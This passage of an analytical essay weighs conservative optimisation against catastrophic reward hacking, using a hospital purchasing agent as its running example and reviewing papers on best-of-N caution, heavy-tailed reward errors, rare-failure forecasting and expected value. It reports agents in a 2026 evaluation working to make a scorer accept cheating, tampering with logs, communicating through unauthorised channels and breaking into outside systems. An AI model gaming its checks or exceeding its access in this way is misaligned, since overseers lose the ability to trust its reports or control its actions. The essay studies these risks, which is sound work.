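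*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) holds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to implement and reduces capability only slightly. It reports a marginal effect on capability for its own method, which adds synthetic text to a model's training data. Its claim about adoption is a reasonable conjecture rather than a measurement.

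*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and claims that the United States and China are rationally minimising the alignment tax in a race to build more capable AI. Its example is that major AI laboratories have shut down safety teams. This anecdote does not establish how large the tax was, whether competition caused the closures, or whether the companies gained any customers as a result.

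A hospital that compares two purchasing agents will probably see little beyond their reported savings. An Unrestricted agent would then appear to save 3.5 million dollars a year more than a Moderate one, although the real difference is 2 million. If buyers choose this way, how much market position a seller loses by offering a more conservative agent depends on all the proxy reward that agent gives up, including the part that has no real value. This too is conjecture until someone measures how buyers choose.

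### When caution improves the answers

The best measurements of losses in true performance come from tasks with an answer key, where researchers can compare the proxy reward with the truth. Many of these experiments use best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to the same question and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation of the proxy. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality first rises with N and then falls, as the selected answers increasingly owe their high scores to the reward model's mistakes. Later work has mostly tried to prevent this decline.

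In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, write up to 512 answers to each question. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When this network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its score. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two harder sets. The table gives the percentage correct with the best-performing number of answers per question, and then with 512.

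| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The incautious system always picks the answer that the reward model scores highest, so the cautious system gives up proxy reward whenever their choices differ. On GSM8K with 512 answers per question, the cautious system still gets 9.6 percentage points more of the questions right. It also beats an incautious system that stops at the ideal number of answers, which a designer would struggle to find without an answer key.

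BigBench-Hard is a more extreme case. The reward model was so misleading on these problems that choosing the answer it scored highest out of 512 gave only 1.7 per cent correct. The system did best, with 22.1 per cent correct, when it ignored the reward model's score entirely and picked the most familiar-looking answer.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer to a different problem from 976th to first. However, the correct answer also followed the required format, and the wrong one did not. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to easier problems are correct but not all follow the format, and that the penalty filters out those that don't. Some of the improvement on GSM8K therefore comes from better formatting rather than better arithmetic.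 The language model and reward models were also small, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

### When caution wastes good answers

Caution can also lead a planner to reject good answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares an optimistic and a pessimistic rule for choosing among sampled answers. The optimistic rule weights answers exponentially by score, as the KL penalty does, with a temperature in place of τ. The pessimistic rule weights them only in proportion to their scores. If one answer scores 0.9 and another 0.5, the optimistic rule at a temperature of 0.1 is about 55 times as likely to choose the first as the second, while the pessimistic rule is only 1.8 times as likely.

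Which rule does better depends on how the scores are distributed. Hsu and colleagues put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that

probability that an answer scores within *u* of the maximum ≈ *u*^(1/κ).

The number κ (kappa) measures how heavy the upper tail is in the proxy scores of ordinary answers. It does not measure tail risk. The share of answers scoring above 0.9 rises from 1 per cent when κ is 0.5, a light tail, to about 32 per cent when κ is 2, a heavy one.

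Hsu and colleagues then derive upper limits on each rule's regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible. With a light tail, high-scoring answers are rare, and the pessimistic rule spreads its choices too widely to benefit from them. With a heavy tail, there is less to gain from picking the very highest scores and a greater risk that errors in the reward model determine which answer is chosen. In that case, the limit for the optimistic rule includes a penalty that grows without bound as the temperature falls. At a temperature of 0.1, this penalty is about 120 times as large as the pessimistic rule's. The optimistic rule therefore has the better limit when the tail is light, and the pessimistic rule when it is heavy, but a rule with a worse limit may still do better in practice.

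Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ for each question from its highest-scoring answers and moves between the two rules accordingly. They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per question. As the number of answers grew, the optimistic rule's accuracy typically rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat both rules in some combinations and only matched the better one in others. For example, it matched plain best-of-N on the science and mathematics questions with one Llama model and reward model, and ended up close to the pessimistic rule on GSM8K with a Gemma pair. The estimate of κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers, and the formula that turns it into a degree of conservatism is a rule of thumb.

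A fixed degree of conservatism lowers true performance wherever the proxy is accurate enough that bolder choices would do better. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier pessimistic method for penalising all unusual answers alike, including the better ones.

### A report that caution backfired

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a different kind of harm, in which conservative training early on makes reward hacking worse later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model, Qwen3-14B, on a fixed set of human preferences with three strengths of β (beta), the penalty for departing from a reference policy. They then trained each version further, on its own answers to GSM8K problems, to raise the average score from three small reward models. They measured damage by subtracting the growth in accuracy from the growth in proxy reward, each relative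 to its starting level, and adding up the positive gaps over the whole run. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

If this result held generally, designers would have to count extra hacking as a drawback of caution, but the evidence for it is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeat runs, although they call for at least three in their checklist for future studies. They describe the ordering as statistically significant, but three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

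The measure of damage is also hard to interpret. The gap was negative for most of the training, so accuracy was doing better than the proxy, relative to where each began. This is the opposite of reward hacking, and the measure does not count it. At the lowest β, the gap at times reached about −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting score close to zero.

The experiment also doesn't isolate early training. The same β set the strength of a penalty during the later stage, so the three versions differed in both stages. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training does the damage by making a model's answers less varied, but their measure of variety was nearly identical in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. They state in the main text that variety falls as β rises, but conclude in an appendix proof that variety rises with β.

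The study does raise the possibility that caution learned in one stage of training may not last through the next. A purchasing agent might learn to imitate careful human buyers and later be trained to increase savings, so the network should test for hacking after the last round of training. *Pessimism's Paradox* recommends keeping β below 1.08, but that figure comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable numbers to three results, and such a curve can match any three results.

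### Conservatism that pays for itself and conservatism as insurance

Yu and colleagues also varied the weight on caution in their GSM8K experiment from 0, where only the reward model counts, to 1, where only caution counts.

| Weight on caution | Accuracy at the best N (%) | Accuracy at N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
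| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 |

Up to a weight of 0.8, each step towards caution raises accuracy, so even a designer who cared nothing about catastrophe would want that much caution. The last step, from 0.8 to 1, lowers accuracy by 1.2 points at an N of 512. The only reason to go beyond 0.8 is to protect against rare events that the ordinary results do not include.

The boundary is imprecise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a 1.2-point difference is about 16 questions, and the true peak could easily lie on either side of 0.8. The boundary also depends on the quality of the proxy. On BigBench-Hard, caution alone beat the mixture, so the range in which more caution improves accuracy may extend to ignoring the reward model entirely.

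Caution improves accuracy more when optimisation is stronger. Raising the weight on caution from 0 to 0.8 added 3.2 points at the best N and 9.8 points at 512 answers. The benefit also depends on the method. Yu and colleagues tried a cruder one, which judged unfamiliarity by predicting the outputs of a random network. At the best N, it lowered accuracy at every weight, from 78.9 per cent without caution to 77.0 per cent with caution alone. This method would therefore not improve accuracy for a designer who could already find the best N.

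A designer can find the boundary only by measuring true performance. The reward model's average score is highest with no caution, so someone who looked only at that score would see every step toward caution as a sacrifice and might reject even the steps that improve the work. Where there is no answer key, the designer needs an independent check on quality, such as the hospital auditors' review.

In the purchasing agent's case, Unrestricted already includes all the caution that pays for itself. Any further caution lowers earnings and serves as insurance. Moving to Moderate costs 2 million dollars a year and removes nine tenths of the danger of a catastrophic hack. Moving from Moderate to Strict costs another 5 million a year and removes the remaining tenth. Whether either step is worth its cost to the network depends on *p*, the probability of the catastrophic hack. The best-of-N experiments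 cannot settle this, because the worst possible outcome in them was a wrong answer.

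## Why the probability of a catastrophic reward hack is hard to estimate

For the hospital network, moving from Unrestricted to Moderate costs 2 million dollars and avoids an expected loss of 900*p* million dollars. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.22 per cent a year, or one catastrophe in 450 years. To justify the Unrestricted setting on these grounds, the network needs evidence that *p* is lower than that.

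### How long a clean record has to be

The most direct evidence is a record of years without a catastrophe. If the years are independent, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of *p* at which such a record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

95 per cent upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

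because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. To bring the bound down to 0.22 per cent, *n* has to be about 1,350, so a single network would need a clean record going back to the seventh century.

A shorter record is only weak evidence of whether an agent is safe or dangerous. If *p* were exactly 0.22 per cent, a record of 100 network-years would still be clean 80 per cent of the time. A short clean record does not show that *p* is high either, because the bound is the largest value that fits the record reasonably well, and the true value could be zero.

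The company that sells the agent could collect 1,350 years of records in one year by pooling 1,350 networks. But the networks would all run the same software, and the same event might trigger the hack in all of them. If the agent turns to forgers only when an epidemic has emptied the warehouses, and there is no epidemic that year, 1,350 clean records provide little more evidence than one.

Testing on simulated orders is faster still. If the agent places 100,000 orders a year, a yearly probability of 0.22 per cent means one catastrophic order in 45 million. By the rule of three, we would need 135 million clean simulated orders. A computer might be able to run that many, but the result would only be as reliable as the simulation.

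### Forecasting from near misses

Testers need fewer trials if they can measure how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate an elicitation probability for each test request, the probability that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. A request that produced no failure in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. The researchers take the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

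The trend is a straight line if one plots −log(−log(highest elicitation probability)) against the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^−8 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in requests, so the predicted highest probability is 10^−2 for 10,000 requests and 10^−1 for 100,000. A tester who saw no failures in 1,000 requests could therefore predict that a deployment 100 times as large would include a request on which the model fails one time in ten.

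Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. In a second experiment, they forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, though they caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

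This is a real advance on counting failures, but a factor of ten is a large error for the hospital network. If an estimate of 0.1 per cent could be ten times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 per cent, and the network's threshold is inside that range. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because they needed to check their forecasts against actual results.

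*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to estimate the probability of rare failures, importance sampling. Researchers make an unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers and correct for how much more often it gives them than the real model does. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer in one sample out of ten, and does so 100,000 times as often as the real model, the real model's probability is one in a million. The method estimates how likely a given request is to produce a harmful answer, but it does not predict which requests will arrive. It also misses any harmful answer that the unsafe version never gives.

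### Inputs that the test lacks

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, while a deployment of ten billion would include it about a hundred times. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind, a forecast based only on common prompts cannot work.

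The 2025 method was tested on real prompts marked as toxic in a collection of chatbot conversations. It forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to another 2,050 was about 60 times too low. The purchasing agent's test would have the same weakness if it contained thousands of ordinary orders and none from an epidemic.

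Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They did this with a small model that had to keep a password secret. The usual test of 44 prompts contained none of the most effective attacks, while the 891 deployment prompts usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But when they removed a safeguard and kept the same division between test and deployment prompts throughout, training made the forecast more accurate by making the model worse, raising the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The remedy also requires a large sample of deployment inputs for training, and they tested it only on kinds of input included in the training.

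A model may also be able to tell when it is being tested, which would make a clean test result weak evidence about what it does elsewhere. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, agents worked for days on ways to make the automatic scorer accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. These agents did not behave better because of the test, but an agent that can work out how a scorer operates may also be able to distinguish a test from ordinary work.

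### An agent that keeps changing

The rule of three assumes that *p* stays the same from trial to trial. If the seller replaces the underlying model every year, 1,350 clean network-years with older models do not establish a bound for the new one. The strength of optimisation matters as much. In the earlier example, lowering τ alone made a deal with the certificate forger about 2,500 times as likely.

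New tools change *p* as well, and a paper from March 2026 claims that they make evaluation progressively worse. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, divide the quality of an agent's work into separate dimensions, such as whether it uses a supplier database correctly. Each tool adds at least one dimension, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With *T* tools, the number of dimensions is at least

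*T* + α × *T*(*T* − 1)/2,

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. They also assume that checking each dimension has some minimum cost. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that designers can check falls towards zero.

For example, if every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. A seller that could run five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100 tools.

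The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Wang and Huang keep α fixed as tools are added. If each new tool interacted with only a few others, the number of dimensions would grow in proportion to the number of tools, and an ordinary budget could keep up. A single check can also cover many dimensions. For example, a laboratory that tests the gloves on arrival will catch a bad batch whichever combination of tools led the agent to buy it. Wang and Huang reply that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but one dimension would be enough if that score accurately measured the true objective.

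Wang and Huang's further claim, that hacking becomes more severe without limit as coverage shrinks, does not follow from their proof. To get from lower coverage to greater distortion, the proof relies on an earlier result that shows only that some distortion exists. In their model, an agent with no evaluated dimensions would divide its effort exactly as its designers want, so distortion cannot keep rising as coverage falls to zero. They report no experiments, although they suggest a good one, which is to give the same model more tools and measure the quality of work that nobody scores. Their warning that tests of an agent with ten tools may not apply to the same agent with a hundred is still plausible, but it does not give a value for *p*.

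### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Designers might hope that a penalty on distance from the reference policy would keep *p* small without their having to know it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the proxy reward has rare, enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a high value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The bell curve is light-tailed, while financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails. (Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently, for scores that crowd near a fixed maximum.)

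The theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Under this assumption, for any target *M* and any positive number ε, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above *M* and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

To construct such a policy, choose a very high score *t* and raise the probability of exceeding it to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. Everything else stays in its old proportions. The high scores then add roughly *c* or more to the average, whatever *t* is. The KL divergence is at most about

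(*c*/*t*) × log(1 / reference probability of exceeding *t*).

With a light tail such as e^(−*t*), the logarithm equals *t*, so the divergence stays near *c*. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. The table shows this for *c* = 10, with e^(−√*t*) as the heavy tail.

| Score *t* | New probability of exceeding *t* | Divergence, light tail | Divergence, heavy tail |
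|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0099 |

In the heavy-tailed case, no value of τ is large enough, because a policy can always gain more score while moving almost no distance from the reference policy. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, but very occasionally does something with a huge false score. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward stays close to the reference policy's.

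Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but it means only that optimisation yields no improvement over the reference policy, which need not be a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' terms. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under the usual penalty, score and divergence both grow during training, in which case the true reward might grow too. They point out that the problem cannot arise if the score has a fixed maximum.

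They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is doubtful in practice, since the features that inflate a reward model's score are often bad in themselves.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search program found a text with an unusually high score, but their reference language model had almost no chance of writing it. A policy that used this text 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from that model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

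El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true goal, and gives an example in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. In this example, raising the measure lowers the goal, and lowers it faster when the error has a lighter tail. A designer who finds that the error has a light tail therefore cannot conclude from this alone that optimisation is safe.

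The other concerns the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the mean squared ratio of new to old probabilities, with the mean taken over the reference policy. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, it rises from 22 to 977 while the KL divergence falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward for a broad family of tails that includes e^(−√*t*).

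They tested the idea by artificially stretching a reward model's scores, because open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. With the KL penalty, a higher proxy reward did not reliably go with a higher score from a second, stronger reward model. The relationship was more consistent with the Rényi penalty. The theorem limits only the proxy reward, so it prevents runaway scores but does not limit the harm that could occur when the score is ordinary.

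### The tail of the scores and the tail of the harm

Even if we knew the exact distribution of the proxy reward, we would not know *p*. Suppose an order from the forger saves the network 5 million dollars and later causes a loss of 1,000 million. The proxy reward is 5, the true reward is −995 and the error is 1,000. The error offsets the loss, so the order looks like any other good bargain. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that two heavy-tailed parts can add up to a light-tailed score in this way. They consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice, but it is the danger the purchasing agent faces.

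An extreme score may also be harmless. For example, a misplaced decimal point in a price list could make an order for a box of gloves appear to save a billion dollars. Designers can also change the tail of the scores without changing the harm. If they capped every order's score at 1 million dollars, the scores would have no tail, but the forger's gloves would still not be sterile. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to take huge losses into account if its designers capped its reward in both directions.

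The mathematics of heavy tails applies to harm when the distribution of losses is known. If the human buyers' losses are heavy-tailed, a planner can stay extremely close to their behaviour and still have a far greater expected loss than they do. But to find out whether the losses are heavy-tailed, the network would need data on the buyers' rarest and worst purchases, for which it has the fewest records.

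### Failures that nobody has listed

Forecasting and importance sampling both require testers to define the failure they are looking for. A network might list 20 ways in which its agent could cause a catastrophe and estimate the probability of each at one in 100,000 a year. The total is 0.02 per cent, well below the threshold. If the failures missing from the list had a combined probability of 0.3 per cent, the true figure would be 16 times as high, and testers could not tell this from the 20 estimates.

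Jones and colleagues discuss another approach, searching for inputs that make the model misbehave. They note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. A long operating record avoids the second problem because it counts every catastrophe, whatever the cause, but it would take the network centuries to collect. The network could run a search this year, but only for failures someone has thought of.

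### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, this happened during cybersecurity evaluations, and most of the activity came from an unreleased, highly capable research model. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. According to Greenblatt, more than a thousand agents took part in the unauthorised communication.

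After this incident, it is no longer reasonable to treat such behaviour as purely theoretical and give it a probability close to zero for capable agents in this kind of setting. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes earlier lapses, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Agents used a shared software system to communicate in unexpected ways in May and compromised it in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. If a developer can overlook such signs in its own systems, more incidents have probably occurred than are known.

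The incident surprised even someone who studies these risks professionally, so a hospital's list of possible failures is unlikely to be complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the full report that Greenblatt summarised. For the report, two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called what happened "an absolutely wild incident" and described being surprised by what the team found.

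None of this gives a rate, because a rate requires the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and that number is not public. The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent researchers would need deep access to models and training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred in training. It is also unclear what to count, because a thousand agents that share a message board are not independent trials, and one could reasonably count the whole incident as a single failure.

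The evaluation conditions were also unusual. Agents instructed to exploit software under reduced safeguards should break in more often than an agent buying gloves. But an agent in ordinary use may run for much longer and have real money to spend, so the rate in the evaluation is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate for the purchasing agent.

Most importantly, an agent can act outside its authority without causing a catastrophe. For the purchasing agent, *p* is roughly the number of serious hacks a year multiplied by the chance that any one of them becomes catastrophic. Suppose auditors found ten serious hacks a year. Then *p* would be 0.22 per cent if one in 4,500 became catastrophic, and 2.2 per cent if one in 450 did. After ten years, the network's auditors would have found 100 hacks, and at either rate there would most likely be no catastrophe among them.

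## The expected-value argument

The hospital network cannot measure *p*, the yearly probability of a catastrophic hack, but it still has to run its purchasing agent at some setting. If it stays at Unrestricted because nobody has proved a danger, it is betting that *p* is low. If it moves to Strict, it is betting that *p* is high. Defenders of expected value want the network to make this bet openly, using the best estimate it can form. Their argument has three premises:

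1. The network can value every outcome on one scale, so it can compare a catastrophe with a year's savings.
2. It can always assign some probability to each outcome, even if the number is only a judgement.
3. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

If all three are true, the network needs no special rule for catastrophes.

### The answer for the purchasing agent

In millions of dollars a year, the expected values are 10 − 1,000*p* for Unrestricted, 8 − 100*p* for Moderate and 3 for Strict.

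| *p* | Unrestricted | Moderate | Strict | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 7.9 | 3 | Unrestricted |
| 0.22% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 3 | Unrestricted and Moderate tie |
| 1% | 0 | 7.0 | 3 | Moderate |
| 5% | −40 | 3.0 | 3 | Moderate and Strict tie |
| 10% | −90 | −2.0 | 3 | Strict |

Unrestricted is best when *p* is below 0.22 per cent, Moderate is best from there to 5 per cent, and Strict is best above that. The upper end of Moderate's range is more than twenty times the lower end, so the network can be very unsure of *p* and still know which setting to choose.

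### Why a best guess misleads

Suppose the network asks its safety team for a single figure, and the team guesses 0.1 per cent. Unrestricted then looks best, by 1.1 million dollars a year. But the team is not at all sure. When the managers press it, it says that *p* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 per cent, and that it finds each tenfold range within those limits equally likely. Statisticians call such a belief log-uniform, and its mean is

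(highest − lowest) / log(highest/lowest) = (10% − 0.01%) / 6.91 ≈ 1.45%.

At a *p* of 1.45 per cent, Unrestricted loses about 4.5 million dollars a year on average and Moderate earns about 6.6 million. The network should use the mean of *p* because the expected loss is proportional to *p*. The values at the top of the range contribute most of that mean.

| Range of *p* | Probability that *p* is in this range | Average *p* within it | Contribution to the mean |
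|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | one third | 0.039% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% to 1% | one third | 0.39% | 0.13% |
| 1% to 10% | one third | 3.9% | 1.30% |

The same thing happens if the belief is centred on the guess of 0.1 per cent instead of on 0.32 per cent, so a poor guess does not explain the result. If the team's range ran from 0.001 to 10 per cent, *p* would be equally likely to be above or below 0.1 per cent, but the mean would still be much higher, at 1.09 per cent. There would be a 59 per cent chance that *p* was below 0.22 per cent, where Unrestricted is the better setting. Moderate would still have the higher expected value, by nearly 8 million dollars a year, because Unrestricted does so badly in the other cases.

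### How much caution expected value can justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) used expected value to estimate how much a country should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. US agencies value an average American's life at about 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

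In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. That figure gives no weight to future generations. If the country also valued one future generation as large as the present one, the best policy would be to spend 29.5 per cent.

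Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones drew them at random ten million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across the draws. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in about 65 per cent of them and zero in 33 per cent, typically where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

These results depend heavily on how effective the spending is, and Jones assumes plausible values for this because no measurements exist. Jones gets the average of 8.1 per cent by finding the best spending for each draw as if its inputs were known, then averaging the answers. A real government would not know which draw described its world, so it would have to choose one level of spending for all of them, which could be higher or lower than 8.1 per cent. Even so, someone who weighs every outcome by its probability can end up favouring a great deal of caution.

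### The case against precautionary rules

Defenders of expected value object to rules that tell people to assume the worst. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumed the worst about both until someone proved otherwise would put as much effort into restricting B as A. The regulator would do better to assign probabilities of causing cancer, say 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, even though both numbers are rough.

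In another of Tomasik's examples, paper mills bleach with chlorine, which produces dioxin, a powerful carcinogen. Someone invents an untested bleach that costs the same and works as well. If the mills assume its by-products are as bad as dioxin, they have no reason to switch, even though the by-products are very probably less harmful.

Phillips-Robins (2022) gives US regulators a similar argument in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*. Suppose a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 per cent chance that its trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator who looks only at the worst case must reject the drug. Yet even if the danger would kill 2 million people, the expected number of deaths from it is only 20.

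Phillips-Robins adds that there are often catastrophic risks on both sides of a decision. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it, so a rule against taking catastrophic risks forbids both doing the research and banning it. The hospital network has a milder version of this problem. Strict earns 5 million dollars a year less than Moderate, and at 10 million dollars a life, that money is worth one life every two years.

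Some supporters of precaution would apply it only to dangers above a threshold of plausibility. Phillips-Robins replies that regulators need probabilities to set the threshold and, once they have them, might as well calculate expected values. This does not quite follow, because it can be much easier to judge that a danger's probability is above one in a thousand than to say how far above. Tomasik says that he is criticising popular versions of the precautionary principle and that his examples may not count against more careful ones.

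Tomasik also thinks that expected value favours going slowly with transformative technologies. If such a technology works, people can use it for billions of years, so a delay loses little by comparison, while a mistake might cause harm that never ends. He accepts, however, that careful developers may need to build defences before less careful ones overtake them. The argument for going slowly is much weaker for the purchasing agent, because the network cannot recover the savings it gives up this year.

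### One scale for money and lives

Some people refuse to put a price on injuries to patients. Defenders of the expected-value argument answer that the network already trades safety against money whenever it decides how many nurses to employ at night, and that stating the price at least lets people argue about it.

A different worry is that choosing by expected value allows too much risk. Suppose *p* is 0.2 per cent. Unrestricted is then worth 8.0 million dollars a year and Moderate 7.8 million, but over twenty years the chance of a catastrophe is 3.9 per cent at Unrestricted and 0.4 per cent at Moderate. Many managers would not accept ten times the risk for an extra 200,000 dollars a year. They might say that averages are a good guide to breakages, which happen often enough to even out, but not to an event that would destroy the network the first time it happened.

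A defender of expected value can agree with these managers, because the scale measures how good or bad outcomes are. Losing 1,000 million dollars may be more than a hundred times as bad as losing 10 million if the larger loss closes hospitals. If the managers count the catastrophe as 3,000 million, Moderate becomes best once *p* reaches just 0.07 per cent, and Strict once it reaches 1.7 per cent.

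This reply works only if the managers fix the price beforehand. If they raise it whenever they dislike the result, they are no longer using the calculation to decide. They should use the same price when they decide how much to spend on fire doors.

### A probability for everything

Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some events, such as a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability. Phillips-Robins answers with Milton Friedman's argument that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, whatever they say. New Yorkers may say that nobody can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they would stay at home if they thought one at all likely.

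Friedman's argument proves less than it seems to. If the network chooses Moderate, it acts as if *p* were somewhere between 0.22 and 5 per cent, and we can't infer a more exact value from that choice. Some people's choices do not fit any probability at all. In the example of the two urns, one holds 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holds an unknown mixture. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red acts as if the chance of red in the unknown urn were less than a half. If the same person also prefers the known urn when betting on black, they act as if the chance of black were less than a half too, so the two chances add up to less than one.

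Defenders reply with Dutch books, which they use to argue that such people are making a mistake. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a manager might pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the agent commits a catastrophic hack, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it does not. The manager spends $1.20 and always gets back one dollar. People whose betting prices obey the laws of probability cannot lose in this way.

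Critics object that a sensible person can decline to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker cannot, since doing nothing is also a policy. But even if we accept this, the Dutch book argument only requires the manager's probabilities to be consistent. A manager who puts *p* at 5 per cent is as safe from a Dutch book as one who puts it at 0.001 per cent, provided each assigns the remaining probability to no hack.

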